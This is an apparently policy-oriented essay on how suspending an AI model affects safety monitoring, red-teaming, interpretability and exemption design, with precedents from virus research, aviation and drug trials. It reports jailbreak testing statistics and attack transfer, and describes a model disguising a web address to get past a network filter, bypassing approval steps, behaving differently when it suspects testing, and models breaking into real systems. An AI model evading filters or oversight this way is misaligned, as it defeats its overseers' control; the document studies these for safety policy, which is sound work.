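The remaining option is to run fewer agents. With a detection rate of 70 percent, the lab must cut harmful transcripts from 20 a day to fewer than 7 to get back to two misses a day. If harm is spread evenly, it has to pause two-thirds of its agents. If harm comes mostly from agents with internet access or control over training runs, pausing only those might be enough. The increase in other work makes this harder. If traffic and harmful transcripts both rose by 17 percent, as OpenAI's other computing did, the fallback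 would miss seven a day.

A lab that keeps its logs can make up some of the lost safety work later. Once the suspended model returns, it can review the 18 million transcripts from those 18 days, about twice as many as Claude reviewed in Anthropic's search. This finds missed cases but doesn't undo the harm. Later review can't replace checks that were supposed to block an action before it happened, so those checks should get the best fallback and the first human reviewers.

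### How much research AI does

The loss to research is harder to measure. In a September post, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI said that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

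In a November update, OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. A team that uses agents to monitor its training runs would therefore notice a suspension much sooner than one that writes serving code.

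Google DeepMind was more sceptical. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the company's view may be changing.

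None of these percentages measures the time a researcher would lose. An agent may write most of the code while the researcher spends the day working out what to ask for and whether the result is right. Calculating the lost time requires an estimate of how much faster people work with the model, and those estimates differ widely.

### Three estimates of the speed-up

The highest estimate comes from Anthropic's staff. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was around four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of this. In an earlier METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

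In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a far lower estimate. He guesses, with low confidence, that AI was as useful to the company as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, about 1.55 times faster without AI. Much of the disagreement may come from what people are measuring, since an employee who finishes one coding task four times faster still has to attend the same meetings.

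Kwa (2026) arrives at a figure in between by starting from the amount of code, in a METR note whose conclusions others at METR dispute. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, the gain in research output *U* depends on the increase in code *M* and the share of time *β* that researchers used to spend coding:

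*U* = *M*^*β*

When researchers spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives 2.83 times as much research (8^0.5). The result changes little if researchers can substitute code for other work more or less easily than this model assumes. It falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to about 2 if AI also needs nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, as weak evidence from 2025 suggests. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

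### What an 18-day cut would cost

All three estimates compare AI with no AI, but a lab under suspension normally keeps its older models. Let *S* be the speed with the suspended model and *F* the speed with the fallback, each relative to working without AI. The loss, in days of work at the normal pace, is then:

18 × (1 − *F*/*S*)

Staff estimates give a rough idea of *F*. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of a twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about fourfold for Mythos Preview. Since two is the square root of four, the last column of the table assumes that the fallback's speed-up is always the square root of the suspended model's.

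| Estimate | Speed with the model | Days lost with no AI | Days lost with an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 1.55 times | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Kwa | 2.5 times | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic staff | 4 times | 13.5 | 9.0 |

The calculation assumes that the June models helped as much as Mythos Preview did, that AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps their colleagues, and that switching takes no time. Opus 4.8, the fallback available in June, was newer than Opus 4.6, so the true loss was probably smaller than the last column shows. Foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again after 14 days, which reduces the range to between 2.8 and 7 days for each person who lost access.

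Not everyone lost access. If, for illustration, 30 people in a team of 100 were shut out for those 14 days, the team would lose about 80 to 210 of its 1,400 researcher-days. That is a real but modest loss for a team that can move its work to another model.

Faster programmers still need computing power for experiments and have to wait for them to finish, so research speeds up less than labour does. Greenblatt's rough formula for research progress raises the speed-up in labour to the power of 0.55. Using the figures in the last column, the formula gives a loss of 2 to 6 days of progress from an 18-day cut that affects everyone. Safety work that needs little computing would lose more.

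Switching also takes time, partly because labs have come to depend on agents for everyday help. OpenAI says that fewer people came to several teams' sessions for helping researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. If agents suddenly became worse at giving this help, researchers would have fewer colleagues ready to answer their questions.

METR staff have since spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure the acceleration. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and they attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If that is right, the company would move at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, and it would lose about 7 days of progress in 18 days without any AI. This falls between the roughly 4 and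 10 days that Greenblatt's formula gives for the lowest and highest estimates with no fallback.

METR's figure is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and the result fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while in a private report it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

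### The same cut slows capability work

A suspension also takes the model away from the people who make AI more powerful, which some people would welcome. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up.

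An order that cuts off the model doesn't help alignment research catch up with capabilities research if it slows both equally. If both lose five days, the lab reaches its next model five days later, with about as much safety research done as it would have had otherwise. Governments and people defending computer systems get five more days to prepare, which may be worth having. Safety researchers catch up only if they keep the model while others lose it, or if they need it less than others do.

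Safety researchers may well need access to the suspended model more than capability researchers do. Capability researchers can switch to another model, much as OpenAI moved most of its freed computing within a week. Safety researchers can also switch models for coding and monitoring, but some of them were studying the suspended model itself. The order also leaves competitors free to keep working at full speed, so cutting one lab's access is a poor way to slow the whole field.

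## Red-teaming and interpretability under a suspension

A suspension can stop research whose results the government is waiting for. If a weak safeguard prompted the order, officials will usually want evidence that a repair works before they lift the order. The company gets most of that evidence by attacking the repaired model, which it cannot do if the order stops everyone from running the model.

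The June letter left some room for this work, but a stop-inference order under the Kill Switch Act would leave none.

### The repair loop

To repair a safeguard, engineers reproduce the flaw, change the safeguard, attack it again, and measure how many harmless requests it now blocks by mistake. If attacks still succeed, or the safeguard blocks too many harmless requests, they start again.

How much of this work needs the suspended model depends on the safeguard. A classifier that takes only text as input is a separate program, so engineers can run it on saved conversations while the model is off. Fable 5's protection against cyberattacks is harder to separate from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic using the model's activations and passes suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. The two results together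 determine whether the system blocks the conversation. When the model is off, it produces no activations for the probe to screen.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier safeguard of this kind, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and its score counted for slightly more than the classifier's in the final decision. A team that could run only the classifier would therefore be testing the part of such a safeguard that has less weight in the decision.

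| Step | Possible with the classifier alone | Needs the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Check whether the classifier missed the saved conversation | Measure how often the technique works and how useful the answers are |
| Change the safeguard | Retrain the classifier on saved or newly written examples | Retrain the probe on the model's activations |
| Attack it again | Rerun a fixed set of saved attacks | Let attackers adapt to the model's replies |
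| Measure false alarms | Score saved ordinary conversations | Score them with the probe too |

Getting past a safeguard often makes a model's answers worse, so engineers need to run the model to reproduce a flaw properly. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. How useful the answers are to an attacker may therefore depend on the technique.

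Even without the suspended model, Anthropic can make an important comparison between what a jailbreak gives attackers and what existing tools already provide. The company began developing a severity scale for jailbreaks after the June dispute and has published a draft. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools automatically scores 0. Amazon's technique would probably have scored 0, since every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit. Engineers needed only Fable 5's saved output and access to the other models to show this. However, Anthropic wrote the scale, so a regulator may want a different one.

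Engineers can start retesting the repaired safeguard with saved attacks. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. About 1.4 percent of the attacks got past their best probe, and combining the probe with a small classifier worked better than either alone. But a saved set contains only attacks that people have already thought of, written for an older safeguard.

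Measuring false alarms is the easiest step to overlook. Cunningham and colleagues measured them on a month of live traffic, and their system flagged 0.05 percent of it. A suspended model has no live traffic, so engineers would have to run it on saved conversations to get the probe's scores. They would need about 47,000 ordinary conversations for each version of the safeguard to show reliably that a repair had not doubled the rate from 0.05 to 0.1 percent. An order that allowed only "red-teaming" might not permit this test, because it uses ordinary conversations rather than attacks.

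Engineers and officials also have to agree on what the safeguard should block. Anthropic says it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and that it blocked many easier cases only as a precaution. By September it had changed what it blocked. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which is close to what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. If an order requires a company to "fix the jailbreak" without defining the forbidden behaviour, no test can show that the company has complied.

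### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers attack the repaired safeguard *n* times and never succeed. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, as in the replay calculation, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate *p* is the value that would make a clean result only 5 percent likely:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean attempts, the upper bound is about 0.1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made another 3,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

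The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every success. They often use a language model to grade the replies, and five of the six graders compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) work this way. Graders can miss successes and can also count harmless replies as successes. If a grader catches only 70 percent of successes, the upper bound after 3,000 attempts with no detected success rises to 0.14 percent.

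Repetition weakens the calculation more. A tester who tries one idea in 100 slightly different wordings learns much less than 100 testers who each try a different idea. Suppose 30 testers make 100 attempts each, and results from the same tester have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. The 3,000 attempts then count as about 144 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 2 percent.

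Even the corrected figure is an average over the attempts these testers made. A real attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success rises over time. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse and share it, and its success rate may be close to 100 percent. Less skilled testers can't rule out such an attack, however many of their own attempts fail.

The tests of Fable 5 before its release show how much results depend on the tester. Outside red-teamers made 2,000 submissions in a private competition, and none succeeded. If those attempts had been independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would have been about 0.15 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps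 of an attack, though it couldn't reliably get a complete one. The competition set harder tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only the competition results would have had too much confidence in the safeguard.

Similarly, competitors made 569,000 attempts to break an earlier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the competition then found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

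Large numbers of attempts can also fail to show that one safeguard is better than another. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on an older system and one in about 198,000 on the final version. If the final version were no better, testers would have expected about 3.7 flaws in that many attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The final version probably is stronger, but these counts alone are weak evidence of that.

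A regulator would learn more from how long skilled attackers needed and what access they had. The one serious flaw in the final version took 30 hours to find. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and outsiders can test that claim. Access matters because Anthropic's automated attacker could go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguard blocked it, while competitors could not. The automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

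### Attacking a substitute

If nobody may run the suspended model, red-teamers can test the new safeguard on an older one. Anthropic did this before the June release, though no legal restriction required it. In a public competition, red-teamers attacked Opus 4.8 protected by Fable 5's classifier and a probe that Anthropic had trained for Opus 4.8 on the same data. They made about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, only two that each worked for a single simple task.

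Such a test is informative about the classifier, which is the same on both models. Cunningham and colleagues compared safeguards on different Claude models and thought the difference between models mattered little, because the system's robustness depended mostly on the classifier. The test is less informative about the probe, which Anthropic had to retrain. It also can't show what an attacker would gain from Fable 5. Anthropic sensibly chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguard and not a lack of ability, but this excluded tasks that only Fable 5 can complete.

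An attack that gets past one model's own trained refusals may work on some other models but not all. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and collected ten replies to each prompt. They measured how similar two models were by how often both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. Across the 380 pairs of models, an attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two were similar. Transfer varied among dissimilar pairs, but no very similar pair showed weak transfer.

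The researchers then tried to make substitutes more similar by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one case this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42, and attacks developed on the imitation worked better against the original. The method hardly raised the similarity between models from the same family. A lab's previous model may therefore already be about as good a substitute as this kind of training can make it.

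Open-weight models are probably worse substitutes for the models most likely to face an order. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks built on one mid-sized Qwen model often worked on other open-weight models, less often on Google's Gemini models, and least often on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the paper, these results do not show that similarity between models causes attacks to transfer. Stronger safeguards on the closed models could also explain the pattern.

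Red-teamers can therefore treat a success on a substitute as a good lead, and engineers can start fixing the classifier at once. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a more capable model may follow a complicated disguised request that confuses an older one. An attack that fails on Opus 4.8 could still work on Fable 5. Small changes to the safeguard matter too. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, needed five days to adapt a jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The final test of a repair has to use the suspended model with the exact safeguard the company plans to release.

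### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers need more than permission to send prompts. Their simplest tool is the probe, which turns a list of activations *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Engineers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A number at a given position in *x* has no fixed meaning across models, so a probe trained on one model will not normally work on another. Engineers can reuse the labelled examples to train a new probe once they have the new model's activations.

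A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds patterns in a model's activations without researchers specifying them in advance. It learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and a person can interpret many of these features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, describes an autoencoder built from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. Its features included "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The dictionary is specific to the model that produced the activations, so a new model generally needs a new one.

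For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mainly on a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. These descriptions can contain made-up details, so Anthropic does not treat them as reliable readings of what the model is thinking. But they showed signs that Mythos 5 was aware of being graded during training, an awareness that Anthropic's sparse autoencoders had failed to measure.

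These tools find patterns that accompany a behaviour. To test whether a pattern causes the behaviour, researchers use steering, which means strengthening or weakening the pattern while the model runs and observing what changes. They often compute the pattern by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a similar prompt that differs in the relevant way. Researchers can reuse the prompt pairs on a new model, but they have to recompute the pattern. They can't steer using saved activations alone, because they have to change the activations and see what the model does next.

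To compare two versions of a model, researchers often use a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for both. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) explains that it needs activations from both models on the same input. For each feature, the crosscoder learns one vector per model. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares a base model with a narrowly fine-tuned version, researchers classify the feature by the lengths of those vectors:

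*R* = ‖*d*_base‖ / (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_fine-tuned‖)

A value near 1 means that only the base model uses the feature, and a value near 0.5 means that both models do. A value near 0 suggests that the feature is new in the fine-tuned model, so a safety team would look at those features first. The team still has to check them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that a common training method can shrink the base model's vector to zero even when the base model has the feature, so an old behaviour can look new.

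*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with a simpler approach that subtracts one version's activations from the other's and trains an autoencoder on the result. Even for a small model of 360 million parameters, the crosscoder had a dictionary of 30,720 features. Teams have to build a new dictionary for each pair of versions. All these methods need access to both versions.

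| Method | Access to the suspended model | Carries over to another model | Has to be rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | Labelled examples | The probe |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large amount of text | Training code and text | The dictionary and its interpretation |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | Training code and grading instructions | The part that translates activations |
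| Steering | Running the model and altering its activations | Pairs of prompts | The patterns |
| Crosscoder | Activations from both versions on the same text | Training code and text | The dictionary for that pair |
| Direct comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | Analysis code | The comparison |

### Do findings carry over?

Even within one model, a tool that works in one situation may not work in another. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three kinds of deception that were not in the training data. Ordinary probes could fail on the new data. The researchers then had a language model select the main directions in the activations that seemed to represent deception in general, and trained probes on those alone. This closed 78 percent of the gap between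 ordinary probes and probes trained directly on the new data in a test about reporting insider trading, but only 25 percent in a test about deliberate underperformance. A team with a good deception probe for one situation would still have to run the model to check the probe in another.

Small models can also give results that look better than they are. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to recognise lies about one subject and then separated lies from truths perfectly on two others. But the lies all followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template instead. A safety team using such a model as a substitute for its suspended one could easily mistake the probe for a general lie detector.

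Work on larger open-weight models suggests that methods transfer between models better than particular findings do. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers trained probes on DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS using one set of four-choice questions, then applied them unchanged to a harder set. Accuracy was 68 percent for R1 and 51 percent for GPT-OSS, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Retraining on a few of the harder questions hardly helped. The same method worked on both models, but the researchers had to find the best layer to read separately for each (layer 39 in R1 and layer 16 in GPT-OSS).

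An earlier version of the suspended model is the most promising substitute. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing mechanisms or added a thin layer on top of existing abilities. If that holds for the suspended model, much of what researchers learned from the earlier version should still apply. Other studies it cites found that training models to follow instructions or behave safely changed particular weights in ways tied to the new behaviour, which may be what worries the regulator.

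Anthropic studied awareness of grading in a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released one, and warned that the differences could significantly change the results. If findings may not carry over between two versions of the same model, a regulator shouldn't assume that they carry over from an open-weight model to a suspended frontier model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different architectures. This could eventually help to test whether findings carry over, but the test would still need activations from the suspended model.

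### When interpretability changed a conclusion

The system card for Mythos 5 gives some idea of what a company would lose. In one audit, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter had rejected its first request. The model's written reasoning described the next attempt as a check on whether the network was reachable, but the command disguised the web address. The natural language autoencoder described the activations at that point as a deliberate trick to get past the filter. Evidence of this kind led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 is aware that it is breaking the rules when it takes some reckless actions. Someone who had only the written reasoning could have called the disguised request a misunderstanding.

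Interpretability also affected how far Anthropic trusted its own tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, and Mythos 5 often showed signs of suspicion. Researchers weakened three activation patterns linked to this awareness and repeated 200 audit scenarios. They had derived one of the patterns from descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched. Weakening that pattern made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. It more readily accepted unverified claims of permission and bypassed approval steps.

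Anthropic cited the limited size of these changes as one reason to think that awareness of testing had probably not undermined its assessment. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because some control patterns with no relevant meaning changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. Anthropic's measures of awareness also agreed only slightly with one another.

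None of this changed the overall rating. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low" in June, with all its interpretability tools available. It raised the rating to "low" in its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 because of the cybersecurity incidents, which it had found by searching records. Interpretability and replay both contributed to a clearer reversal that month, when Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of those incidents. If a company lost its interpretability tools for a few weeks, its rating would probably stay the same, but it would have less reason to trust that rating and would find it harder to explain why its model misbehaved.

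### What to save before access ends

A lab can preserve some of this work by saving activations while it still has access. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), with two bytes per number. Saving every layer takes 2 megabytes per token, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens takes 200 gigabytes, or 2 gigabytes if the lab saves only one layer. When Anthropic measured awareness of testing, it sampled 300 tokens from each transcript. Saving every layer for that many tokens would take 600 megabytes per transcript in this example. A lab could store that much for thousands of important transcripts, though not for all its traffic.

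With saved activations, researchers could train a probe for a new concept, run existing autoencoders and compare the suspended version with a later one on the same text. They couldn't steer the model, try a new prompt or check whether a probe still works in a situation that nobody recorded. The lab would also have to protect the files from theft.

Red-teamers can prepare too, by training an imitation of the model on its answers to harmless requests. They should do this before any suspension order arrives, because the July FRONTIER Act's clause on derived models could cover an imitation or probe trained afterwards.

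## Writing an exemption for safety research

Researchers can do only part of the suspended work with saved activations and imitations of the model. They can do the rest only if the order lets them keep using the model itself. A safety exemption is a clause that allows this. It can define the permitted work by its purpose, by a list of activities, by naming the people who may do it, or by the setting in which it happens.

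### Four ways to describe what may continue

An exemption by purpose permits any work done for safety. annawang's waiting-period proposal takes this form, since it would allow only safety testing of a new model. The drafter doesn't have to predict what researchers will need, because the clause already covers any new kind of probe a safety investigation requires. But engineers may run the same prompts to repair a safeguard or to improve the product, and the logs will look identical. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need a written plan for each study, filed in advance, to compare with what the team ran and who received the results.

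Regulators also learn little about the risk of research from its purpose. A 2017 US policy on dangerous viruses exempted surveillance work from review. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, criticizes this exemption, pointing out that a new virus strain is no less dangerous when the research is done for surveillance.

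A list of permitted activities is easier to apply, because engineers can tell whether a job is on the list and an inspector can check the job log against it. The list might include replaying the incident, attacking the repaired safeguard and recording activations. However, it covers only what the drafter remembered, and a drafter could easily permit red-teaming but forget the test for false alarms. Lists also go out of date. A list of interpretability methods written a year before Mythos 5 might have left out the natural language autoencoder that revealed the disguised web request.

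The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June, quoted by Axios, exempted people regardless of what they were doing, so it protected safety work that no official had thought of. It also let a foreign salesperson use Mythos 5 to draft advertisements, while a foreign red-teamer still needed a licence to test Fable 5, the model with the disputed filters. Outside researchers gained nothing unless their organisation was on the government's approved list. An exemption by person is the easiest kind to inspect because an inspector only has to compare the accounts that used the model with the approved names, but this check does not show what those people used the model for.

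An exemption by setting permits any experiment on a system with no outside connections. It suits dangers that depend on the model reaching other computers, and it leaves researchers free to change their methods. It excludes monitoring of live systems and tests on the real internet, and it does little to stop an insider from copying out a dangerous answer by hand. An inspector has to examine the cables and network settings, try to connect to the outside from inside the system, and repeat the check during the work. A signed statement that the system is offline would not be enough, because it could be wrong. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during the tests in which they broke into real systems.

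An order can combine these descriptions. For example, it could let named people perform listed activities on isolated machines, and consider purpose only when someone asks to do anything else. Each added condition excludes some useful work, so the drafter should be able to say which danger each one addresses.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for those that might make certain viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. The viruses were influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, which are severe respiratory diseases. The pause followed safety lapses with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at federal laboratories, although none of those lapses involved gain-of-function experiments.

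Much related work fell outside the pause. The U.S. Government (2014) explained in answers to common questions that scientists could continue computer modelling, flu surveillance that did not strengthen a virus, and experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. For work inside the pause, the head of the funding agency could grant an exception by finding in writing that the work was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

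The definition still stopped some research meant to protect people. Mice are mammals, and several teams were altering the MERS virus to make mice ill so that they could test vaccines and drugs. KRCU Public Radio's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, granted exceptions in December for all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies. Inglesby, who had criticised earlier bird flu experiments, supported the coronavirus researchers because they were not trying to make the viruses more contagious in people. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, did not apply for an exception but asked the government to define the dangerous experiments better so that he could continue the others.

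Inglesby argued from risk, but the formal test for an exemption was urgency. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that even necessary research did not qualify if it could wait for the new policy that would end the pause. The government planned to finish that policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted 38 months, until the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it on 19 December 2017. An experiment that can wait nine months may not be able to wait three years, so a test of urgency works badly when nobody knows how long a suspension will last.

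The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. By the end, its director, Francis Collins, counted 21 paused projects, 10 of which had received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Case-by-case review therefore allowed nearly half of the paused projects to go ahead. ASPR's *Research Reviews* records that two paused projects redirected their money to other research under the same grants. A lab that lost access to its model might similarly move its staff to an older one.

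This pause resembles an AI suspension in that the same experiments could cause a disaster or help prevent one. But it withheld federal money, so it did not bind privately funded laboratories, and it only asked researchers on existing federal grants to stop voluntarily. More importantly, refusing a virus experiment can prevent the creation of a dangerous new virus, whereas a suspended model already exists and does not become less dangerous when a red team is barred from testing it.

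### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. Its two-page order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), still allowed special permits for flights without passengers, including flights for storage, repair and production testing. It also allowed experimental certificates for aircraft used to support approval of a design change. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

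When the FAA issued the order, it did not yet know why the planes had crashed. The order refers only to similarities between the accidents and the possibility of a shared cause. Officials still allowed for testing a repair, so a regulator facing an unexplained AI incident could also allow tests of a fix before the cause is known.

The permitted work took a long time. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes repeated tests of new flight-control software, tests with crews from four airlines, and certification flights in the week of 29 June 2020, more than 15 months after the order. Experts who had not worked on the plane's original approval reviewed the changes. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) still required repairs to existing US planes before they could fly again.

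Testing a repaired safeguard requires someone to run the suspended model, just as testing a repaired aircraft requires someone to fly it. An official can make a test flight much safer by keeping passengers off the plane, which leaves mainly the crew at risk, and they know about the danger. An AI test may endanger strangers on the other side of a network connection. Aviation law also had rules for test permits that the FAA could cite in its order. An AI regulator without such rules has to write the test conditions into the suspension order.

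### Clinical holds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely suspends research through clinical holds, which are orders to delay or stop a trial of an experimental drug. Its drug centre had 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's staff, distinguishes a full hold, which stops every trial under an application, from a partial hold, which lets some trials or parts of a trial continue.

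A model that monitors other AI systems needs an allowance like the one the FDA can make for patients already taking an experimental drug when it puts a trial on hold. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that the FDA recently placed a partial hold on a trial of lorigerlimab, an experimental cancer drug, because of serious safety events in four patients, including one treatment-related death. New patients cannot join the trial, but those already receiving the drug may continue (CURE, 2026). Under a full hold, patients should come off the drug unless the FDA specifically permits otherwise for their safety, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010).

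Under the FDA's *Guidance for Industry and Clinical Investigators*, if a researcher's misconduct endangers patients, the agency may also place a hold on other studies involving that researcher. An AI regulator could apply this idea more narrowly by withdrawing one researcher's permission while letting the rest of the team continue.

The FDA can impose a hold on a trial by telephone, but it must send written reasons within 30 days. The manual requires the letter to list the steps the company must take. When the company responds, officials have 14 days to say if the response is incomplete. If it is complete, they must decide whether to lift the hold within 30 days of receiving the response. They may also replace a full hold with a partial one. If they miss the deadline, the hold stays in place. A decision that took 30 days would have come too late in June, when the controls on Anthropic lasted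 18 days.

Drug companies file their trial plans with the FDA in advance, so officials can see which studies a hold will stop. The Commerce Department had no comparable list of Anthropic's safety experiments. A regulator that wants to write partial suspensions should ask labs for such a list before an emergency.

### The case against any exemption

Someone could accept these precedents and still oppose an exemption for AI. If running the model is dangerous, it remains dangerous when a researcher does it. If the danger is that someone can access the weights, research gives more people a reason to keep them accessible. The incidents of 2026 make this a serious objection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, so an exemption for testing could have permitted the activity that caused the harm.

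A well-built facility may not prevent this. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who opposed many gain-of-function experiments, told reporters that human mistakes had caused "accident after accident" in laboratories. He was more worried about an infected worker walking out than about the building failing. Anthropic's configuration error was also a human mistake, and a team working urgently under a suspension may make more.

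Some safety research creates a new danger, such as a copy of the model trained to pursue sabotage. Epstein describes a 2013 rule for federally funded flu research under which scientists could strengthen certain viruses only if natural evolution could produce the same result. A virus that could not evolve naturally would probably threaten people only if it escaped from the laboratory. A deliberately misaligned copy of a frontier model deserves similar suspicion if ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it.

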